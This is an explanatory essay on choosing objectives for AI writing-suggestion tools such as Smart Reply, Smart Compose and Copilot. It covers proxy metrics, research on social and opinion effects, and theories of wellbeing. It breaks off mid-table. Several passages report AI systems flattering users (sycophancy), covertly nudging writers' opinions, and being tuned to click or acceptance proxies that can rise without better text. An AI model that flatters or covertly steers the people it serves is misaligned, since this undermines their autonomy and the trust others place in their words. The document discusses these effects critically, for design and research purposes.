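# Choosing and testing objectives for AI writing suggestions beyond speed, including relationships and wellbeing

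## How suggestion systems work and where their objectives sit

A suggestion system is software that proposes text, or comments on text, which a person may accept, edit or ignore. Most people meet these systems in email and messaging apps. The simplest kind offers a complete reply. Gmail's current version, Suggested Replies, uses the conversation so far to draft one-click responses in the user's own style, according to Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. Sentence completion proposes the end of a phrase while the person is still typing. Gmail's version, Smart Compose, is on by default and covers five languages, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*.

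Other systems comment on an existing draft. In Outlook, Coaching by Copilot reviews an email and suggests changes to its tone, clarity and likely emotional effect on the reader. Microsoft's *Get email coaching with Copilot in Outlook* describes a button that applies all the advice at once by regenerating the email, so the feature can write as well as comment. Some tools, such as Gmail's Help me write, write the whole message from the start. *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google extended Help me write to many more workplace and school accounts in November 2026.

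Each of these products has an objective, which is whatever its makers built or tuned it to increase. Makers can rarely measure the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. The most familiar proxy in this field is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that users accept.

An invented example will help to keep these terms apart. A messaging app has a reply suggester, and a friend writes: "Can't make dinner, rough day." The app can offer:

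- A: "No problem!"
- B: "No problem, sorry about your day. Talk later?"
- C: "What happened?"

A is probably what most people would send, and it takes no thought to tap. It settles the dinner but doesn't mention the rough day. B acknowledges the day and lets the friend say more. C asks about it directly, which some friends would welcome and others would find intrusive. The most likely reply isn't necessarily the best one for the friendship, and the message alone isn't enough to determine which reply is. Somebody has to choose what the app should favour, and in a working product that choice is made in several places.

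### Smart Reply, stage by stage

Google launched Smart Reply, an early reply suggester, in November 2015 in Inbox by Gmail, then a separate email app. Google described the system in unusual detail in *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), which began from a survey of several million emails and their replies. About a quarter of the replies had 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) or fewer. Replies that short seemed like something a phone could offer ready-made.

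The core of the system is one formula:

best reply = argmax P(r | o), over all r in R

Here o is the original message, r is a candidate reply, R is the set of replies the system may offer, and P(r | o) is the probability of r given o. "Argmax" means the r that makes this probability largest, so the system picks the permitted reply that a person would most probably send in answer to the message.

The probabilities came from an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. Google trained it on real email, adjusting the network to maximise the sum of log P(r | o) over the replies people had written. Taking logarithms turns a product of many small numbers into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged. So the system's first objective is to imitate what people wrote. It doesn't measure whether a reply was hurried or whether the recipient was glad to get it.

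This kind of imitation also favours short replies. The network computes a reply's probability by multiplying together the probabilities of each word given the words before it. No probability can exceed one, so adding words can lower the product but never raise it. A and B open with the same two words. After that, A needs only an exclamation mark and a stop, while B needs nine specific words and punctuation marks. A will probably score orders of magnitude higher because it is shorter, whichever reply is better for the friends.

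The next stage is the approved response set, R. Kannan and colleagues gave "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone" as examples of probable replies that a company would rather not show its users. They therefore took a few million of the most frequent anonymised sentences in the data and grouped them by intent, using an algorithm that started from about 100 hand-labelled clusters. Human raters then checked whether replies belonged in their clusters. The objective at this stage is a house style that is correct, inoffensive and suitable for almost anyone. Only common single sentences could get in, so B, which is two sentences and rather particular, would probably never have been a candidate. Later scoring could not have added it.

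Then comes the penalty on generic replies, which has the best-known story in the field behind it. An early prototype would suggest "I love you" in answer to seemingly anything. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) traced this to the training objective: the engineers had asked for likely responses, and "I love you", like "Thanks" and "Sounds good", is extremely common in email. When the incoming message gave the network little to go on, a common phrase was the safe bet. The engineers' remedy was to adjust each reply's likelihood by a measure of how common the reply is in general. In its simplest form that means ranking by P(r | o) divided by P(r), or how much more likely than usual this message makes this reply. Some invented numbers for the dinner message show how much can turn on it:

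| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability in general | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No problem!" | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| B: "No problem, sorry about your day. Talk later?" | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 20 |
| C: "What happened?" | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |

A ranks first by a wide margin on raw likelihood but last on the ratio. Full division can reward a reply merely for being rare, and Kannan and colleagues applied only a light version. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", that version still pushed a bare "Yes!" out of the top ten.

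Miklós (2015) gave a slightly different account in *Computer, respond to this email*, the product announcement published the same day, crediting feedback from Google employees who had tried the feature at work. Both remedies may well have played a part. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 17* seems right to class the case as a failure of specification, in which a system's behaviour departs from its designers' true intentions. The entry also alleges harm to Gmail users, which fits poorly with Google's two accounts, since both place the problem in testing before launch.

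The prototype's three most likely replies also tended to be the same reply in different words, such as "How about tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." Google added two rules to diversify the suggestions. The first drops any reply with the same intent as a higher-scoring one. The second adds a refusal when the top two replies include a clear yes and none of the top three is a no. The system then searches again among negative replies only and puts the highest-scoring one in third place. The network gave refusals low scores, which Kannan and colleagues thought might be because people say yes more often in email or prefer to decline less bluntly. They added the rule anyway, "to give the user a real choice".

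That is a judgement about what users are owed, and it overrides the likelihood model. When Google switched the diversity stage off and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click-through rate (how often users tap a suggestion they are offered) fell by about 7.5% relative, which would take a rate of 10% down to 9.25%. Following the principle therefore also raised clicks here, but it may not in other cases. Diversity of intent is also narrow. A and B both accept the cancellation, so the first rule would probably treat them as duplicates and keep A.

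The trigger, a smaller network that runs first on each incoming email, determines whether the user sees any suggestions. It estimates the probability that the user will answer the message from a phone, and no suggestions appear if that probability is below a set threshold. Suggestions appeared for roughly 11% of messages. Kannan and colleagues wanted the trigger to screen out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics, where a short reply would be out of place. But the label they trained it on recorded only whether someone had replied. The trigger could therefore withhold suggestions for a message like "Rough day" only to the extent that similar messages tend to go unanswered on phones.

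They added that it might be worth showing suggestions slightly too often, since an unused suggestion does very little harm. That is a fair point about clutter, but a breezy "No problem!" under a message about a bad day does harm when someone taps it, and the system counts that tap as a success.

### The measure that approves a launch

Beyond the objectives of these individual stages, a company uses an overall metric to judge whether the product works. For Smart Reply, Kannan and colleagues named the fraction of messages for which people used it, which was 10% of mobile replies in Inbox. By May 2017 the figure was about 12%, according to *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017). This is a share of replies sent, whereas a click-through rate is a share of the occasions on which suggestions appeared. An acceptance rate is a share of individual suggestions, so it cannot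 exceed one third if the app shows three buttons and the user can tap only one. The three measures are easy to confuse, and a product can improve on one while getting worse on another.

The approving measure can also overrule the design beneath it, as the 2017 rebuild of Smart Reply shows. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, replaced the LSTM with a faster model, which they trained to tell the true reply to an email from replies to other emails. Common replies turned up constantly among the wrong answers, so the new model scored them too low. Asked "Did you manage to print the document?", it favoured "It's printed." over "Yes, I did." The team added a bonus for common replies:

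final score = model score + α × log P(r)

where P(r) is again how probable the reply is in general, and α sets the size of the bonus. They tuned α in live experiments. Their yardstick was the conversion rate, the percentage of times users click one of the suggestions when they appear. With the bonus, that rate rose from 67% to 88% of the old system's level, and better data and a richer model later took it to 104%.

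Google penalised generic replies in one version and rewarded them in the next because the two models erred in opposite directions. In the second version, Google used clicks to decide how generic the replies should be. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that they "approximated" usefulness by the conversion rate. In the dinner example, A gets the bonus.

Sentence completion inherited much of this design. In *Smart Compose*, Wu (2018) gave the aim as drafting emails faster, and in *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained their model on the same kind of log-probability objective. The system shows its top suggestion only when a length-adjusted confidence score exceeds a threshold. Before any live trial, the team compared models partly by exact match, which measures how often the suggested words are the same as those the person went on to write. This test counts any other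 wording as a miss, even if it is better than what the writer had in mind. Speed was also a constraint, since suggestions had to arrive within 60 milliseconds for 90% of requests, and the team passed over more accurate models that were too slow.

Chen and colleagues addressed gender bias in Smart Compose outside the model's training. In testing, the model suggested "him" after a sentence about meeting an investor and "her" after one about a nurse, so they removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. Optimizing for prediction alone would not have led to this choice, because the pronouns were presumably often correct.

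Programming assistants, which complete code as Smart Compose completes sentences, are a clearer example of tuning for acceptance. GitHub built the original version of its assistant, Copilot, to get the highest acceptance rate possible. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company's engineers then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. They now also count the characters that users accept and keep, and they release a new model only after A/B tests, which give different users different versions, show a significant improvement.

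Acceptance rates can also rise substantially without better wording. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), developers accepted 4.9% of 5,460 code suggestions that appeared without delay, compared with 15.4% when there was a fixed delay and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their behaviour. The phases ran one after another and the later ones were much smaller, so other changes may account for part of the rise. Still, a threefold increase after a delay was added is a reason to be cautious about using the acceptance rate to measure how good the text is.

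### What language models changed

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions, removed the need for a fixed list of replies. A system built on one can write one kind of reply as easily as another, and can imitate a particular person's style. Gmail's suggested replies now draw on details from the user's emails, such as flight times, and match the user's tone, though Google's help page restricts this personalisation to eligible Workspace and paid AI plans. Sounding like the writer is a new objective, but it still favours past habits, so someone who has always answered friends curtly will get curt suggestions.

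Suggestions also grew longer, which makes acceptance harder to define. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) had 120 people answer letters to legislators, some with no help, some with sentence suggestions and some with full drafts from GPT-3, an early large language model. Of the 120 replies in the full-draft group, writers sent 31 unedited and discarded the draft entirely for only 2. On average, about three quarters of the final text came from the model. If a writer keeps most of a draft but rewrites its most important sentence, some measures count the draft as accepted and others as rejected. In the sentence group, the acceptance rate varied with how people asked for suggestions. They accepted 60.5% when they had highlighted the passage they wanted to answer and 36.7% when they simply asked for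 a continuation.

Full drafts save time. Fu and colleagues' participants finished three letters in 8.5 minutes on average with full drafts, compared with 16.4 minutes without help. Those who got sentence suggestions kept a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of deciding what the message says. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on phones, found that replies written from full drafts were 77% longer than unaided ones, while those written with sentence-level help were 27% longer. Longer messages take longer to read, and a measure of the writer's time leaves this out. Effects on language and relationships need to be studied separately.

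The model itself can now learn when to show a suggestion, without a separate trigger. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model directly on what users accept and reject. In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. These values reflect a judgement that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless interruptions. The real reward is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher accept rate. The total number accepted therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so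 almost all of the gain came from interrupting people less.

An objective can also be an ordinary sentence. The system in *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) observes what a user is doing and infers an aim, in one case "Strengthen the narrative argument". It then uses that aim both to generate suggestions and to evaluate them. This is far easier than retraining a network, but if the system infers the wrong aim, it may rate suggestions highly for meeting that wrong aim. In the messaging app, a team could write "reply briefly and warmly" and show users B the same afternoon. But if the team uses acceptance rate to decide whether to keep the change, and hurried users tap "No problem!" more often, it will return to A by the next release.

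## What suggestions change besides speed

The messaging app's suggestions affect the friend who receives "No problem!", and possibly the person who sends it, even if the team behind the app only wants to save users some typing. Before the team picks a new objective, it makes sense to list what the current tool already does to writers, recipients and people who never use it. Some of these effects are pleasant, and a team that doesn't know about them could easily remove them by accident.

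### Smart replies between strangers

The most direct evidence on reply suggestions predates large language models. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on Google's smart replies. The researchers built a messaging app that let them control who saw suggestions and record who tapped them.

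For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 438 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each of the 219 pairs chatted about the problem of employers on the site who unfairly reject finished work, and had to agree on the three changes that would help most. The researchers randomly chose, separately for each person, who would see suggestions from Google's reply system. Participants didn't know whether their partner had suggestions, or whether any particular message came from a suggestion.

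Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages, and people with access to them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. That's a decent result for a tool meant to save time, but Hohenstein and colleagues tested more than efficiency. They gave people questionnaires about their partner's cooperation, dominance and affiliation, which is roughly how warm and friendly the partner seemed. People also guessed how often their partner had used smart replies, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always").

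People rated partners who actually used more smart replies as more cooperative and friendly. But they rated partners who they thought had used more smart replies as less cooperative and friendly, and more dominant.

Both can be true because people were bad at guessing. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in suspicion. Many smart replies must have passed for the partner's own words, and people probably also suspected some partners who had typed everything themselves. In the dinner example, a friend who receives "No problem, sorry about your day. Talk later?" may feel cared for if they take it at face value, but brushed off if they think the app wrote it.

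Only the finding about actual use is causal, because Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned access to suggestions and used that to estimate the effect of using them. They did not randomise whether people suspected their partner of using suggestions. Someone who found their partner cold or stilted may have concluded afterwards that a machine was doing the writing, so the dislike may have come first. The researchers held actual use constant in this comparison, but the partner's manner could still explain the result.

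The size of the causal effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimate for affiliation is 21.8 points when a partner goes from using no smart replies to using only smart replies. The scale is about 29 points wide, based on the scoring formula in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2021). An estimate for such a large change in use is mostly extrapolation, because the researchers excluded six pairs who had mainly tapped suggestions. For a rise of ten percentage points in use, the estimate is about 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.6 to 3.7. Excluding the six pairs is reasonable in a study of conversation, but they would be the tool's greatest successes if it were judged by acceptance rate.

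The suggestions also affected people who may not have had access to them. When a partner used more smart replies, the other person's messages became more positive, even when the researchers excluded that person's own smart replies. Only the person with access gained speed.

The second experiment was about tone. The researchers randomly assigned pairs of participants (291 in the published paper, 299 in the 2021 version) to receive positive suggestions such as "I can't agree more", negative suggestions such as "No you are not", Google's own suggestions, or no suggestions. VADER, a program that uses a word list and some rules, then scored each conversation from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

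Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions or Google's, by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. Google's suggestions had much the same effect as the deliberately positive ones. The evidence is mixed on whether Google's suggestions make conversations more positive than having no suggestions. The 2021 version of the paper claimed that they do, but in the published analysis they didn't make conversations significantly more positive (p = 0.58). The first experiment did find a small rise in positive tone when people had access to suggestions.

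When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences between the groups mostly disappeared. So people passed on the tone of the suggestions they tapped, while their own typing stayed much the same. Whoever writes the suggestions therefore has some control over the mood of other people's conversations, and a designer could try to choose suggestions that help a relationship.

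Hohenstein and colleagues listed the main limits of their experiment in 2021. The participants were anonymous strangers doing one contrived task at desktop computers, and the ratings captured a single moment. An experiment on strangers can't detect effects that depend on the history between friends. For example, a bare "No problem!" from a friend who normally writes three paragraphs could worry the person who gets it.

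### When recipients know about the AI

Later researchers have randomised the thing that Hohenstein and colleagues could only observe, namely what the recipient believes. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the group, it was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had in fact written all four emails. Some participants learned that Alex had written every word, some that AI had written the whole message and some that it could be either. The rest received no information about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits such as sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness, which the researchers standardised and averaged into one score:

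| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

The drop from 0.39 to −0.94 is about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, even though the emails were worded the same. One participant called the AI-using Alex "lazy and insincere". People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as kindly as those who knew a human had written the email, apparently without thinking to discount it for possible AI use.

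Zhu and Molnar also worked out how likely the unsure group thought AI was. They assumed that an unsure person's impression is a weighted average of the other two:

unsure impression = p × (impression if AI) + (1 − p) × (impression if human)

Here p is the probability that AI wrote the message. With the scores above, 0.13 = −0.94p + 0.39(1 − p), which gives a p of about 0.2 (they report 19.4%). They argue that this estimate is too trusting because 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, but the 46% is a share of people, while p is about a single message. On average, the participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of days, and presumably not for every message on those days, so a guess of one in five could be about right. The group that heard nothing is better evidence of naivety, because its implied p is about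 zero.

These emails were imagined, and the AI condition was extreme because Alex hadn't changed a word. Tapping a four-word reply may bring a much smaller penalty. Still, the penalty for known AI use has also appeared in many other settings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not people had already suspected it.

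The narrative review *Human 2.0?* suggests that people object less to the AI than to the idea that the sender has outsourced a personal effort. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read hypothetical messages of apology or blame, with or without a label saying that AI had helped. They treated labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. On this account, people give the sender of a warm reply credit because a cold person would be less likely to write it. If an app can supply the warmth, the reply shows less about the person who sent it. This fits the smart reply results rather well, since the sender gets credit for kind words as long as the recipient believes the sender chose them.

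Zoe Purcell and colleagues found that 477 British adults rated open use of AI in communication as more acceptable than secret use, by 3.41 to 2.72 out of 5. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that the participants also expected other people to use such tools more than they would themselves. So people want senders to disclose AI use, but think less of senders who do. Labeling every suggested reply would be honest, but the maker of a suggestion system might well lose the improvement that Hohenstein and colleagues measured. No experiment described here tested a label on a short reply between friends.

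### How the writer comes across

Tools based on language models write far more of the text than smart replies did, so recipients have more text from which to draw conclusions about the sender. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these conclusions. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's agreement score, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their view. They changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

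The researchers then showed both versions to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI. The readers judged the paragraphs and their writers on 29 dimensions, and the two versions differed on every one. On scales of 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 more optimistic, 4.5 friendlier and 3.7 less angry with AI help. They also seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. The odds of readers placing them in a higher bracket for education were 5.3 times as great.

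People want some of these changes from a writing tool. The writers gave an average tolerance score of 80.8 to seeming clearer, but only 35.0 to seeming more extreme. Yet most of them accepted text that had both effects. Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that AI tends to exaggerate people's opinions, but the warning had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it.

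AI writing also affected readers' decisions and views. In a follow-up experiment, 802 new readers each received 20p per round and decided how much to give the author of a paragraph. They were told the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56p more when AI had written the paragraph. The difference was 0.58p when the AI version had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.49p when it had changed that impression a lot. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs shifted readers' views by 1.41 points more than human ones on a 100-point scale, and nearly all of that difference came from the paragraphs that had most changed how the writer came across.

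This agrees with the smart reply experiment's finding that AI wording helps the sender when the recipient doesn't know about it. Röttger and colleagues point out that personal writing may work differently from political writing, and their readers knew nothing about the writers. One polished text might change a landlord's or new colleague's estimate of someone's education, but it is unlikely to change a close friend's.

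### What writers come to think

Suggestions can also change the writer's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this, using GPT-3, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. Writers with the slanted assistant were twice as likely as unassisted writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to express the same view in a survey afterwards.

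One objection is that the assistant's arguments may simply have convinced people, as arguments in a newspaper might. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another got suggestions of about 24 words, all favouring the tests, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and then had no further help.

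On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to matter in addition to the arguments themselves. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. These people selected themselves, so the comparison isn't as clean as the main one. But people who refuse every argument for standardised tests are probably more likely to oppose the tests to begin with, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. A product audit based on acceptance rates would miss this effect because these participants accepted nothing.

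In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance, then had 1,097 people write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the system continued with a claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions again moved toward the AI's side, while those of people without suggestions did not change. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's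 *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, and neither group's opinions shifted any less.

Nobody has yet established why this happens. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their views to match what they have just written, or work out what they think by looking at it. The suggested arguments may also be the easiest to remember when people answer the survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes the writing process: the interface draws attention to the suggestion, and the writer develops the idea in their own tone and with their own experiences until it reads like their own reasoning. That evidence isn't strictly causal, and the effect may depend on the assistant having strong opinions.

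In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the suggestions. They also measured attitudes soon after the writing, so it's unclear whether the shift lasts. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) notes that paid online workers have less reason than ordinary users to make sure an accepted suggestion says what they mean, which could inflate the influence of longer suggestions in particular. Writing an essay about fracking is also very different from texting about dinner, and none of these experiments tested whether tapping "Sounds great!" makes someone like a plan more.

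However, a system can have a slant that nobody intended. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, reports on a study of AI tools that tidy up social media posts. The tools consistently nudged posts toward one side of a debate, even when told to preserve the meaning.

### Writing that grows more alike

If millions of people use the same few models, their writing may converge, which would affect even people who have never used a suggestion. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal et al., 2024) studied 118 people from India and the United States, who wrote with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions pulled the Indian participants toward Western writing styles. They also saved the Americans more time, so the tool's intended benefit went disproportionately to people whose writing already resembled the model's.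 The sample is small, and "Indian" and "Western" each cover many ways of writing, but a product team could check its own data for the same pattern by comparing time saved across groups of users.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied writing on a much larger scale, with more than 880,000 texts. It scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured the variance, or how widely the scores spread around their average. In a controlled test, three language models polished or rephrased 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the variance fell. The paper reports that the significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50% across its datasets and models.

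Variance is in squared units, so these percentages make the change sound bigger than it would look to a reader. A 50% fall in variance narrows the typical distance from the average by about 29%, and a 21% fall narrows it by about 11%. There were also exceptions, such as when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the research papers and the variance rose by about 23%, although that increase was of borderline statistical significance.

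Sourati and colleagues also looked for the same trend in published writing. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, variance declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Months with more AI-written text tended to precede further declines in the stories and abstracts. The researchers found no such link for the news articles, and the abstracts had been growing more alike since before ChatGPT. The timing suggests that ChatGPT may have contributed, but there could be other causes. The controlled test used whole texts that a model had rewritten, but people can reject suggestions, so a suggestion system may well have a weaker effect.

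Writing style carries information about the writer, and some of it is lost when styles converge. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess authors' traits from their writing, and its accuracy score fell by about six percentage points on the rewritten texts. Rewriting also made the software judge authors as older, more left-wing, less empathetic and more often male. The lower empathy seems to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' finding that human readers saw AI-assisted writers as friendlier. But the two studies used different texts, and software that counts word patterns may not react as people do, so the human ratings are probably the better guide for a messaging app.

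Röttger and colleagues also found that readers' impressions of writers converged. The AI version raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unconfident on their own, but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. This may be a relief to an anxious writer, but it also makes it harder for readers to tell who is sure of what they are saying. Something similar could happen with mood between friends. If the app gives everyone the same cheerful reply, a friend loses one way to notice that somebody isn't doing well.

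People who don't use AI suggestions can also come under suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research in which the trust penalty arises when people believe that some of the content comes from AI and some doesn't. The paper itself is about the online book market, where readers can suspect any book whose origin they can't check, including books that people wrote without AI. A messaging app that offers suggestions to some of its users creates the same kind of mixture.

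The products in these studies had social effects even without a social objective. An audit of the reply suggester could start with the effects below. Most of the evidence comes from studies of strangers, essays or imagined emails, so each row is an effect to check for in the app's own conversations.

| Affected party | Possible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Seems warmer and more cooperative if the recipient takes the words as the writer's own | Hohenstein and colleagues: randomised access, one chat between strangers |
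| Writer | Seems lazy or insincere if the recipient learns that AI wrote the message | Zhu and Molnar: randomised, imagined emails |
| Writer | Moves toward opinions in the suggestions, even without accepting them | Jakesch and colleagues; Williams-Ceci and colleagues, as Dolan reports: randomised, deliberately slanted tools, short-term |
| Recipient | Writes more positively when the partner uses smart replies | Hohenstein and colleagues: randomised access, modest effect |
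| Recipient | Trusts the writer more, and is easier to persuade, because of AI wording | Röttger and colleagues: randomised, political paragraphs |
| People who type everything themselves | Lose goodwill when others wrongly suspect AI | Hohenstein and colleagues: correlation only |
| Writers whose style differs from the model's | Save less time and drift toward the model's style | Agarwal and colleagues: 118 people in two countries |
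| Readers in general | See less variety, and learn less about writers from their style | Sourati and colleagues: controlled rewrites, plus trends over time |

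## Choosing the goal and deciding whose interests count

After the audit, the team knows roughly how its reply suggester affects people. It still has to decide which of those effects it wants, and more data won't settle that. For example, the team could see making users seem warmer than they are as the purpose of the product or as a fault. At least six goals are plausible, and they favour different replies to a message like "Can't make dinner, rough day."

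| Goal | What it would favour | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The user's immediate approval | A, "No problem!", the quickest to tap | With most of the others whenever the user is in a hurry |
| The user's considered preferences | Often B, which mentions the rough day, but A for someone who likes short texts | With immediate approval, and with relationship quality if the user wants some distance |
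| Relationship quality | B or C ("What happened?"), depending on the friendship | With the user's own wishes, and with agency if the app supplies the warmth |
| Wellbeing | B may cheer up the friend, while A spares a tired user a long conversation | Between the two people |
| Agency | Several different replies with none preselected, or an empty box | With speed |
| Skill | A hint such as "Your friend mentioned a rough day", after which the user writes the reply | With speed, and with the wishes of people who don't want a lesson |

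Relationship quality only makes sense as a goal for relationships that the user wants to keep, and an app can't reliably work out from the messages which ones those are. If the person cancelling dinner has cancelled the last five, and the user has quietly decided to let the friendship fade, a system tuned for closeness would keep offering B. It could also harm someone who is trying to get away from a controlling partner.

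The same problem arises in a milder form with users' skills. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith note that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. They accept reliance on the AI that the person "would endorse on reflection". By that test, a user who finds condolences hard to write and wants to improve should get hints, while a user who just wants to confirm a time should get a button.

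### What it means for a life to go well

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes, and philosophers disagree about what that consists of. Derek Parfit set out the usual three accounts in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the first, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasant experience and little unpleasant experience. On the second, it goes well if people get what they want, usually provided they are well informed and thinking clearly. On the third, some things, typically including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

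These accounts lead to different conclusions if the user taps B without reading past the first two words. The friend feels cared for and never finds out how the message was sent. On the first account, the friend has gained something and lost nothing. On the second, the friend presumably wanted somebody to care, not just to feel as if somebody did, and still doesn't have that. On the third, the exchange has probably added little to the friendship, however nice it felt.

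The best-known objection to the first account is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give anyone a lifetime of convincing, pleasant illusions. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Defenders of the first account reply that people may just dislike such a drastic change. On a much smaller scale, a reply suggester can also give the recipient a pleasant illusion, such as the belief that the sender chose the words, without asking whether the recipient wants it.

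Each account leads to a different product. A team that believed in the first would ask people how they felt after a conversation and favour replies that lifted their mood. It would have to watch for sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because flattery feels good. A team that believed in the second would ask users what help they wanted and build that, although people's wants can be hasty or badly informed. A team that believed in the third would need someone to choose a few goods in advance, such as close friendships and the ability to write one's own messages, and might show a hint where the other teams would show a reply.

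The team can look for designs that do reasonably well on all three accounts without resolving a dispute that philosophers haven't settled. For example, a design that reminds the user that the friend had a rough day, then leaves the user to type the reply, would probably qualify. It is slower, and some users will find it annoying.

### When behaviour misreports what people want

The second account seems the easiest to build, since an app can record what people choose and infer that they want what they keep choosing. Economists call this inference revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that it can fail even for a company whose only aim is to make its users happy.

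They compare such a company to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host assumes the guest enjoyed them and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

Their model splits a user into two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, and follows them through a feed of posts or videos. Each item is worth v to the reflective self for as long as that self is still interested. Time spent on an item costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive self grabs the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average:

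items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the reflective self wanted and the second covers the ones that came after. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. Here is what happens with v = 3 and W = 1:

| Version of the feed | q | p | Items consumed | Net benefit |
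|---|---|---|---|---|
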